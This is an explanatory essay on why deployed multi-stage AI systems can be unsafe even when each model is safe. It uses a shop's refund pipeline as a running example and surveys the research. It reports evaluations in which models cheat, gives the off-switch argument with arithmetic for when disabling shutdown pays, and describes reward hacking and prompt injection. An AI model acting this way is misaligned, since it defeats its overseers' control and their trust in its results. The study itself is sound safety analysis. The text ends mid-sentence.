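# The safety of deployed multi-stage AI systems compared with the safety of single models

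## What a deployed AI system consists of

The safety of a deployed AI system is the extent to which the whole product, meaning its models, ordinary software and the people who run it, avoids unacceptable harm in use. Model safety covers only the model, a trained network that turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind used in most current AI products, takes in text and returns probabilities for the next piece of text. A model is stored as a file and cannot look up an order or pay anyone until engineers connect it to software that can. The resulting product may do harm even if the model passed every test its developer ran.

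A deployed AI system is made up of components, each of which may be a model, a search step, a tool, a filter, a permission rule, or a person with a set task. When one component's output becomes another's input, the components form a pipeline, or multi-stage system. Many papers use the term "compound AI system" instead. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces that term to a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. The post described how better results were increasingly coming from combinations of components rather than from a language model alone.

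Chen and colleagues write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components, and D the design that connects them. Two products with the same models and components can behave differently if their designs differ. For example, a filter that checks incoming email stops different things from the same filter placed in front of outgoing payments.

### A refund claim from email to payment

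Take an online shop that uses an assistant to settle refund claims. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked, and she wants her $64 back. Her claim passes through these stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reader model | The customer's email | A claim record: order number, item, amount, reason |
| Search step | The claim record | The order from the shop's database, and passages from the refund policy |
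| Decision model | The claim record, the order and the policy passages | A proposed action (pay, refuse or ask for more information) and a draft reply |
| Filter model | The proposed action and the draft reply | Pass, or block and send to the clerk |
| Permission rule | An action that passed the filter | A route: sums up to $200 go to the tools, larger ones to the clerk |
| Clerk | Large claims and blocked ones | Approval, a changed amount or a refusal |
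| Tools | The final action and reply | A payment to the customer's card, and an email |

The search step fetches order 4417 with a plain database query, but it usually finds the right part of the refund policy by similarity. In the method Chen and colleagues describe, software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the query in the same way and returns the few chunks whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the query's. The decision model therefore receives the passages that most resemble the claim, which are usually, but not necessarily, the ones that govern it.

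A deployed system also includes a harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness by what it controls, including which text reaches the model, which tools the model may call, where the system stores its working state, and when the run may stop. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions they prepare beforehand, and "harness" only for the software that then runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops this distinction on the grounds that running systems keep rebuilding those instructions and descriptions.

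The harness also supplies much of a model's input. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog based on its customers' records, found that standing instructions, policies and tool guidance made up 69% of all the text sent to models in March 2026. In the refund assistant, the reader model would receive a page or more of the shop's instructions, followed by the customer's four lines about a kettle.

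An agent, in the strict sense, is a model in a harness that chooses and carries out a series of actions. The refund assistant as described hardly qualifies, since the shop fixed the order of the stages in advance. It would become an agent if the shop let the decision model choose whether to search again, write to the customer or pay. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a similar case in which Claude, the company's model, handles expense claims by transcribing, categorizing and submitting the receipts from a business trip. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again.

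Permission rules determine which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's own products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and the shop's $200 limit is the same kind of rule, based on an amount. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agent products, shows that practice varies considerably. Six products, all business platforms, can start work when an event such as a new email occurs and finish it without human involvement. Four browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as payments.

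*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which includes interviews with 20 teams with systems in production or pilot use, describes a pipeline of roughly this shape. One team's system automates insurance claims. It always looks up the coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. A second model gives each response a confidence score. Responses with low scores go to human experts, along with a random sample of those with high scores, so that the experts have some chance of catching errors that the second model scored highly.

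### Alignment, robustness, distribution shift and hazard

A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Suppose the shop trained its decision model on the ratings that customers leave after a claim. Customers who get a refusal leave poor ratings, so the model might learn to approve nearly every claim. It would then be misaligned even if it understood the refund policy perfectly. Intentions are also often incomplete. For example, an email may mention two orders without making clear which one arrived broken. Anthropic considers getting agents to pursue the right goals one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development. It trains Claude on deliberately ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than making assumptions.

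Robustness concerns unusual or hostile inputs, and whether a model still performs acceptably on them. For the reader model an unusual input might be a photograph of a crumpled receipt. A hostile one might be a sentence in the email that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The textbook chapter *Safety* states the usual formal version. For a model f, a distance d between inputs and a small bound ε:

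d(x, x′) < ε implies f(x) = f(x′)

In words, inputs that lie close together should get the same output. An email with a typing error should yield the same claim record as the email without it. The distance d is hard to choose. "The kettle did arrive" and "the kettle did not arrive" differ by one short word but call for opposite decisions, so if d only counted changed letters, the condition would wrongly require the same output for both. No useful model can satisfy the condition everywhere, because if it sorts claims into valid and invalid, some claims lie right next to the boundary.

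Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a component and the inputs it receives in use. The shop tests its reader model on emails from American customers and then opens in Germany, where people write 1.250 for what an American writes as 1,250. The model may then record a claim for that amount as $1.25. Inputs can also shift when the customers stay the same. If the shop replaces its reader model with one that writes terser claim records, the decision model will receive records unlike any in its tests. In their interviews, Pan and colleagues found a related problem: new models could break workflows that engineers had fitted to the old ones, and some teams kept the old models running alongside the new.

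By these definitions, alignment and robustness describe a model, whereas a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. *Safety* uses the example of a delivery robot that is going too fast while failing to recognize pedestrians, which hurts nobody unless a pedestrian is there. For the refund assistant, suppose the order database records sales and deliveries, but the shop records refunds in a separate accounting program. The assistant will then pay a valid claim under $200 even if the shop has already refunded that order. This does no harm as long as each customer writes only once, but a customer whose confirmation goes to spam may write again and be refunded twice.

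### Reliability and safety

Pan and colleagues, following a 1990 standard from the engineering association IEEE, define reliability as the chance that something will run without failing for a given length of time under given conditions. On this view, a component fails when it departs from its specification. A system is safe if, as a whole, it does no unacceptable harm. *Safety* counts financial loss and stress as harm, as well as injury. A system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse, though people often treat the two as one property.

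The double refund shows that a reliable system can be unsafe. The reader model copies the right order number from both emails. The search step returns the order as the database holds it, and the decision model applies the policy correctly to the documents it receives. The filter model checks for abusive replies and sums above the purchase price, and there are none. The payment tool pays $64, as commanded. Tests of each part against its specification would find nothing wrong, yet the shop refunds the kettle twice, and would do so many more times if customers learned of the flaw. A more accurate reader model would, if anything, let more duplicates through. *Safety* lists three ways in which reliable components produce accidents: unforeseen interactions, wrong assumptions, and use outside the conditions the designers planned for. The double refund results from the wrong assumption that an order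 in the database has not been refunded.

Suppose instead that the reader model gets the amount wrong in one email out of ten. The shop adds a few lines of ordinary code that compare the claimed amount with the price on the order and send every mismatch to the clerk. It also restricts the payment tool to the card used for the order, and holds each payment for a day so that the clerk can cancel it. This system is unreliable but safe against wrong amounts. The errors take up the clerk's time and annoy some customers. A misread order number could still bring up a stranger's purchase, so the shop also needs to check that the sender's address belongs to the account.

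*Safety* retells an older illustration from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A valve that releases gas as the pressure rises makes the tank safer, even if its walls are thin. Similarly, halving the reader model's error rate halves the number of wrong payments but leaves each remaining one as costly as before, whereas the check against the order stops wrong payments from going out.

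*Safety* concludes from this that safety is a property of systems and that a model by itself cannot be unsafe. Some researchers dispute the claim about models for certain dangerous capabilities. Either way, the practical advice is to treat every model as an unreliable component and design for its mistakes.

### How common multi-stage systems are

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%. AI agents are more common in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller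 organizations stayed at 22%.

There is less evidence on how companies build these systems, and some of it comes from companies that sell AI. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of over 500 technical leaders, 57% of organizations used agents for multi-stage workflows. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of deployed systems combined several models, but only 22 respondents answered that question. Half of the 20 teams they interviewed also combined models, usually to save money on easy subtasks or to handle speech or chemistry as well as text. Sixteen of the 20 used fixed workflows like the shop's.

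In Datadog's records, more than 70% of customers that use language models use three or more of them, though an organization may run them in quite separate products. Only 18% of requests to agent applications involved three or more service calls, and 59% involved just one. A request that makes a single service call may still pass through a permission rule and a clerk. Long chains of models are therefore probably the minority, while a model with a few other components around it is common.

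Most of these systems also include people, at least nominally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by agents that run on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Claude classified the calls and could not detect reviews that happen later in a customer's own software. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund assistant does after every decision, including those no clerk has read.

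## How AI safety research is divided

AI safety research is divided into conceptual and technical work. Researchers doing conceptual work study what a very capable AI agent would try to do, and whether people could still correct it. Their main concern is existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently cut short its potential. The best-known early writers in this area are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Researchers doing technical work study how often existing models fail, on which inputs, and how to make them fail less. The two groups accept different things as evidence, so a result that persuades one may not interest the other.

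### Arguments about goals and measurements of failure

Conceptual researchers start with assumptions about an agent and work out what follows. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on two claims. One is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not ensure good intentions. The other is that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as money, computing power and their own continued operation.

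The computer scientist Stuart Russell condensed the point about continued operation into a remark about a robot: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the robot cares only about delivering coffee and succeeds with probability s if nobody interferes. Somebody may press its off switch first, with probability q. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − q)s. If it disables the switch, the delay lowers its chance by c, to s − c. Disabling the switch is therefore the better choice whenever

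s − c > (1 − q)s, which simplifies to c < qs.

With s = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the robot gains by disabling the switch if the work of doing so takes less than nine percentage points off its chance of success. The result holds for any goal, not just coffee, that the robot can reach only while it is on. Much of the alignment theory that followed is about finding agents to which the result would not apply, such as "corrigible" agents, which let people correct them or turn them off.

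This derivation holds only if the robot chooses actions by comparing their expected results, has information that it can be switched off, and has no goal except the coffee. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained model meets these conditions.

Technical researchers change a model's inputs in a known way and count the errors. For a widely used test from 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich took ordinary photographs and added 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and digital noise, each at five strengths. A model scores well if it still recognizes what the photographs show. Researchers who study attacks instead look for the smallest change to an input that makes the model change its answer. Anyone with the data can repeat these tests, but they cover only the corruptions or attacks that somebody thought to include, and only models that already exist.

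*More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) calls the two approaches "Philosophy" and "Engineering". Both sides consider AI systems with the wrong objectives a serious problem, but for different reasons. The Engineering side points to cases like Facebook's recommender system, while the Philosophy side points to arguments like Bostrom's. Both also care about distribution shift, but they disagree about which part of it is hard. Someone on the Philosophy side may expect more training data to solve the problems of self-driving cars, but still worry about whether a system will behave well in situations for which people could not supply training data even in principle.

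Steinhardt, who came from the Engineering side, argues that most machine learning researchers give too little weight to thought experiments and that the philosophers give too little to data. In a comment on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a later post in the series, he guessed that people in machine learning normally make predictions with 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to 50/50. He based the 95/5 estimate on his impressions of colleagues, not a survey.

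### One list in 2016, four areas in 2021

Steinhardt had already helped bring the two sides together. With Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others, he wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, using a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase in its way (negative side effects). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might cover its camera (reward hacking). It cannot ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from occasional answers what to throw away (scalable oversight). It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distribution shift).

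The list mixed the concerns of both sides. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect negative side effects with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a machine more intelligent than people. Safe exploration and distribution shift already had a technical literature. Researchers could now study all five problems on existing software, whether or not they expected superintelligence. But the robot in the original paper works alone, and the paper contains little about what happens when one machine's output becomes another machine's input.

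Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, replaced the five problems with four broad areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, then tied the areas to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is a chemical plant. Its owners can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Applied to the refund assistant, the online shop's pipeline for settling claims, the four areas look like this:

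| Area | Aim | Factor it reduces | Example in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks and unusual inputs | Vulnerability | The reader model ignores instructions hidden in an email |
| Monitoring | Notice hazards | Exposure | An alarm goes off when refunds to one card suddenly rise |
| Alignment | Make the model itself less hazardous | Hazard | The decision model does not approve bad claims to win good ratings |
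| Systemic safety | Reduce risks from the organization and society around the model | All three | The clerk has enough time to read each claim |

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe safety as an emergent property of people, organizations and machines together, and they object to the demand that every safety paper directly link its results to a particular failure. However, they use "systemic" to cover issues well beyond a single product, including competitive pressure, misuse and society's ability to reason clearly. They do not treat the connections between the parts of one pipeline as a separate research area, and address them mainly through design principles, such as giving each component no more permissions than it needs.

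Researchers also described these problems differently for different readers. Hendrycks and a co-author later covered many of the same problems for people concerned with existential risk. They explained that the 2021 paper had addressed academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The same robustness experiment can therefore be presented as ordinary engineering in one place and as protection against catastrophe in another, which makes it hard to count the two bodies of work separately.

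### Counts of papers and co-authors

The closest thing to a count of AI safety research comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. The search, which ended on November 1, 2023, found 2,783 papers, of which 383 remained after screening.

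Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data or corrupted inputs. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included proofs about agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code, as well as the few papers directly about existential risk. Most methods were algorithms that researchers had built and tested, though these often lacked proven guarantees. About 10% of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without any experiment.

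Peer-reviewed safety research was mostly technical, at least until late 2023. The review does not measure how much conceptual work existed, because it leaves out most preprints and two websites where much of that work appears, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Its search for "robust" also favors robustness research. The division between technical and conceptual work has changed over time. Studies that train simulated agents used to concentrate on the technical difficulties of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that more recent ones explicitly try to match the rewards to human goals.

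Two larger studies measure a different split, between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers study harms such as biased hiring software and who should be held responsible for them. Conceptual and technical safety research both fall on the safety side. For example, Roytburg and Miller's list of safety keywords includes "instrumental goals", a term from conceptual work, and "out-of-distribution", a technical one. So neither study measures the separation between conceptual and technical researchers, though both show how separately people with related concerns can work.

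Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but the division seems milder in some of their other results. Of these authors, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. Most of that concentration comes from having a few very prolific collaborators, since the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety researchers with ethics researchers, slightly more than the 15.0% for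 pairs within ethics.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers and had a language model score each one on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". A paper on blurred photographs would get this label simply because it had no reason to discuss ethics, so the label doesn't imply a deliberate refusal. The scores are also rough. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

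The remaining 163 papers are more informative about technical work. Of these, 59 seriously combined safety and ethics, and none addressed robustness to attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Safety and ethics researchers mostly engage with each other on questions of values, such as whose preferences a model should follow. Only six of the 163 papers discussed the idea that individually safe systems may be unsafe together. The researchers did not look for this theme in papers outside this group, so it may be more common within safety research than the six suggest.

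### Does work on distribution shift mainly speed up deployment?

In 2020 Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, argued that making models more robust does little to prevent an existential catastrophe, though many technical researchers assume it makes the world safer. He rated research areas by how much they would help prevent such a catastrophe, and gave work on distribution shift one point out of ten. He reasoned that companies will pay for this research anyway, because they cannot sell products that break whenever conditions change. Each advance then lets them release products sooner, which leaves society less time to prepare laws and institutions. He gave preference learning, a central part of alignment research, the same score for similar reasons.

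The interviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* singled out the question of which safety problems industry will solve for commercial reasons and which it will leave alone.

Critch's argument depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases a product once its reliability reaches 6 on some scale, and reliability starts at zero and rises by one point a year. The product comes out after six years. If research doubles the pace, it comes out after three years with the same reliability.

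Another researcher replied that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases its product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 12, and each rises by one point a year. Again the product comes out after six years, with 6 points each. If reliability improves twice as fast, the product comes out after four years, with 8 points for reliability and 4 for speed. In general, if reliability rises by g points a year and speed by h, reliability at release is 12g/(g + h), which increases with g. Under this rule, research on robustness brings the release forward and makes the released product more reliable.

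Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that one may treat it as the only factor. Neither of them offered data. Many companies release products whose language models still make mistakes, and they rely on the rest of the system to contain those mistakes, which suggests a third possibility. Pan and colleagues describe fixed workflows and expert reviewers that serve this purpose.

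A company like that can use a better model to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose the shop's reader model used to get the amount wrong in one email out of ten, and a new version does so in one out of a hundred. If the shop still pays only claims up to $200 without asking the clerk, it will lose less money. But it might raise the limit to $2,000. Leaving its other checks aside, the most it could expect to lose per claim would be the same as before:

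0.1 × $200 = 0.01 × $2,000 = $20

But a single error could now cost ten times as much, and the clerk would see fewer claims. The model's added robustness would have been used to reduce supervision, much as Critch feared, even though the release date would not have changed.

Other replies defended the research itself. Developers can test a model for traits such as honesty only in situations they can set up before release. Research on distribution shift is largely about making sure the results of those tests still hold after release. Regulators would need the same assurance. If a law required that chatbots never pass themselves off as human, developers would have to train them to comply and then make sure they did so in every conversation.

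Critch's own arithmetic supports these replies. He imagined an operation, such as handing a task to an AI system, that happens a million times and could each time lead to disaster. To be just 55% sure of avoiding disaster altogether, people would need each operation to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%. Hendrycks and Mazeika express such figures as "nines of reliability":

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

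where p is the probability of success, so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Critch's figure comes to about 6.2 nines. A thousand trials without a failure support only about 2.5, because an operation that fails three times in a thousand would still get through all the trials about 5% of the time. Even that assumes that conditions stay the same. Critch himself described the step from 1,000 safe trials in a controlled setting to a million uses in a changing world as a problem of distribution shift.

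His argument therefore applies best to failures that would put customers off, such as a delivery robot that stops whenever it rains. Companies will fix those anyway, and fixing them brings the release closer. The argument applies poorly to failures too rare to show up in a company's tests, because nobody is delaying a product over them and preventing them can hardly bring the release forward. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest asking whether a project improves safety relative to a system's general capabilities, which is a more useful test than the name of its research area. Work that improves both may leave the balance no better.

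### Models and systems on both sides

Critch thought that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, and that this would not be enough once many systems interact. He wrote that an AI system needs a suitable structure as well as a suitable objective to fit safely into society, and he wanted researchers to examine the structure inside the system too. This criticism differs from the one about deployment, and it applies to both conceptual and technical research.

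*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is a conceptual report about more than one agent. It relates 29 directions of AI research to existential risk and introduces the idea of "prepotence" (CHAI, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, 2020). An AI system is prepotent if its development would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change (*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*). Because the definition concerns effects rather than intelligence, a network of fairly ordinary systems could in principle meet it, even if none of them had planned the result.

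Eric Drexler had gone further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which questions whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as developing new services. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, although none of them would need long-term goals. Safety would depend largely on how people combine the services and what each is allowed to do. Most of the systems that Pan and colleagues examined have fixed steps and narrow tasks, so they look more like Drexler's services than Bostrom's agents. One objection to Drexler's view is that companies may prefer agents that act without waiting for instructions, and some now sell them.

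Technical research also has a tradition of studying whole systems. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post by Francis Rhys Ward, contrasts "longtermists", who worry about smarter-than-human AI, with safety engineers, who have long worked on complex machines such as aircraft. Safety engineers set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them, from tests, mathematical verification and expert judgment. Ward, who had worked with the engineers at York and was moving to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values, wrote the post to encourage the two communities to learn from each other. It is a personal account with no figures.

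The publication counts could easily miss these engineers' work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review left out papers whose lessons applied to only one field of use. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity threats or general software engineering. A paper on how a hospital's scheduling software handles a model's mistakes might not appear in either study.

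The choice between studying a model and studying a system therefore cuts across the division between conceptual and technical work:

| | One model or one agent | A whole system or many agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual work** | Alignment theory, such as the off-switch argument and the search for corrigible agents | Drexler's AI services; ARCHES |
| **Technical work** | Robustness tests of one model, such as corrupted photographs and attacks | System safety engineering, such as hazard analysis for a robot and the people who work beside it |

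The refund assistant shows why the columns matter. It pays some customers twice because the order database does not record refunds. An alignment theorist would ask what the decision model is trying to achieve, and a robustness tester would send the reader model misspelled emails. Neither would have much reason to open the shop's accounting program. A safety engineer would start from the ways the shop could lose money, and would be more likely to notice that the program and the database are not connected. But if the decision model had learned to approve nearly every claim because refusals bring poor ratings, the alignment theorist's question would be the right place to start.

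## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

Engineers assess the safety of a self-driving car in the setting where people will use it, including the roads, speed limits and weather. Developers of large language models mostly look for dangers that do not depend on a particular use, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the developers' work "upstream" safety and the engineers' work "downstream" safety. For the refund assistant, the company that trained the decision model works upstream, and the shop works downstream when it asks whether a stranger could use the assistant to get a customer's address. Researchers disagree about how much the shop can learn from the upstream results.

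### The case against safety as a model property

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think upstream work can settle few safety questions. They made the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. It is mainly about misuse, from fraud to students cheating on homework, and it has four steps:

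1. Whether an output does harm depends on what people do with it.
2. The model usually receives only the request, and a user with bad intentions can leave out anything that would reveal them.
3. The model therefore has to treat a harmful request and a harmless one alike, by answering both or refusing both.
4. Refusing both costs too much, because most people who make such requests have ordinary reasons.

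They conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to lure people to a malicious web page. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many legitimate office emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Defenders can check the link itself with email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

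A longer essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), extends this to attacks with many steps. Each request to the model may look ordinary, while the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's program. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider giving the model more information about its users so it could judge their intentions. They reject the idea because the model would need a great deal of personal data, which attackers could try to extract. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave early experimental evidence that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe alone.

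The claim that refusal costs too much is the part most open to dispute, since the cost differs from one kind of request to another. Suppose a fraction p of a group of similar-looking requests is harmful. Each harmful answer adds harm H, and each refusal of a harmless request loses value V. Refusing the whole group is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)V.

If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, and a legitimate email is worth $1 to its sender, refusing every request is worthwhile only if each phishing email does more than $9,999 of harm. Most phishing emails end up in a spam folder, so refusing to write any emails makes no sense.

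The answer can be different when V is small. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as an exception to their argument. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented, which makes the case much like phishing. They corrected the essay, but added that many developers make their models refuse all nudity, which they consider a reasonable tradeoff. They still accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

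For biological weapons, the argument is about the harm, H, which could be so large that refusing is the better choice even if very few requests are malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that H should include only the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. They call this "marginal risk" and argue that it is limited here because the information is already on the internet and the hard parts are getting materials and working with them in a laboratory. A reader commenting on the AI as Normal Technology site objected that the internet's present level of danger is a poor standard for new products. I expect that objection to matter more as models start to help with laboratory work as well as reading.

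### When the model does matter

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Another commenter thought the original essay had confused the claim that good model properties are not enough to make a system safe with the claim that bad model properties cannot make a system unsafe. The second claim does not follow from the first.

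A formula from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, helps to separate these claims. They write the behavior of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is everything built around the model, such as instructions, memory, search and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises. Their example is a clinic that asks a model about a drug interaction. In one version the model answers at once. In the other, the surrounding software makes it first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. M is identical in both, so no test of M alone can tell the clinic which version is safer.

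Under the same formula, a safety property of the model would have to hold for every S and C, or at least for all those that people are likely to use. The two best candidates are a lack of dangerous knowledge and a harmful tendency that persists across harnesses.

Knowledge matters most in open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and close suspicious accounts. Once it publishes the weights, other people choose S and C and can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to protect such models by removing hazardous biology from the training data, which leaves less knowledge for anyone to recover. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about biological threats, more than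 ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in models of proteins. Filtering out viral proteins weakened larger models more on tasks involving viruses, and the damage was harder to undo in larger models.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the strongest evidence for safety as a model property, because their protection stays in the model file wherever it is copied. But these models could still use harmful knowledge if someone put it in their input, so a model that lacks the knowledge may become dangerous again in a system with a search tool that retrieves it. Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason to doubt that restrictions on models will suffice. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate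 that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, and they recommend defending against later steps of an attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology. Filtering one model also does little if an equally capable unfiltered one is available, so its value depends on how many developers do it.

The evidence on harmful tendencies is more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found models cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants clues that an agent could use to cheat, compared six models in their makers' harnesses and in one general harness. Claude Opus 5's average cheating rate rose from 48.8% in its maker's harness to 60.3% in the general one, and Muse Spark 1.3's rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51.7% to 49.2%.

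None of these three models stopped cheating when the harness changed, so the tendency belongs at least partly to the model. But a company that switched Muse Spark to the general harness would see more than twice as much cheating from the same weights. Two harnesses are also a small sample of those in use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) emphasizes that outsiders build most of the harnesses a model will run in, and good behavior in the developer's harness may not carry over to theirs.

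Abilities seem to carry over between harnesses more reliably than safety scores do. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tested the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses and found that its skills as an agent transferred well. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that deployment conditions mattered more than the model family for high-risk errors, while *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found small average effects on safety from two of three harnesses, but large effects in opposite directions for individual models.

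Narayanan and Kapoor would also place the main defense against harmful tendencies downstream. They argue that organizations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well on less important ones, so a system that pursues its instructions in absurd or dishonest ways would fail early. The cheating results weaken this argument. Companies sell models that cheat in about half of such tests, and customers use them for real work. Customers may still withhold the most serious decisions, but a shop that buys one of these models needs to know about the tendency before it can design around it.

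Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that no amount of work on a general-purpose model can prevent its misuse. They neither show nor claim that such work is useless. Their critics have shown that some dangers come from the model itself, but not that removing those dangers makes the whole system safe. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) concludes that developers should limit dangerous abilities in the training data, in the weights and in the surrounding system, because each kind of control fails in different ways.

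### A proof with three capabilities

A system can also be unsafe when nobody is trying to misuse it and every component does its job. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of this claim. He starts with a list of capabilities, which are things that a model, a tool or a person in the system can do. He then adds rules of the form "these together enable that", for example:

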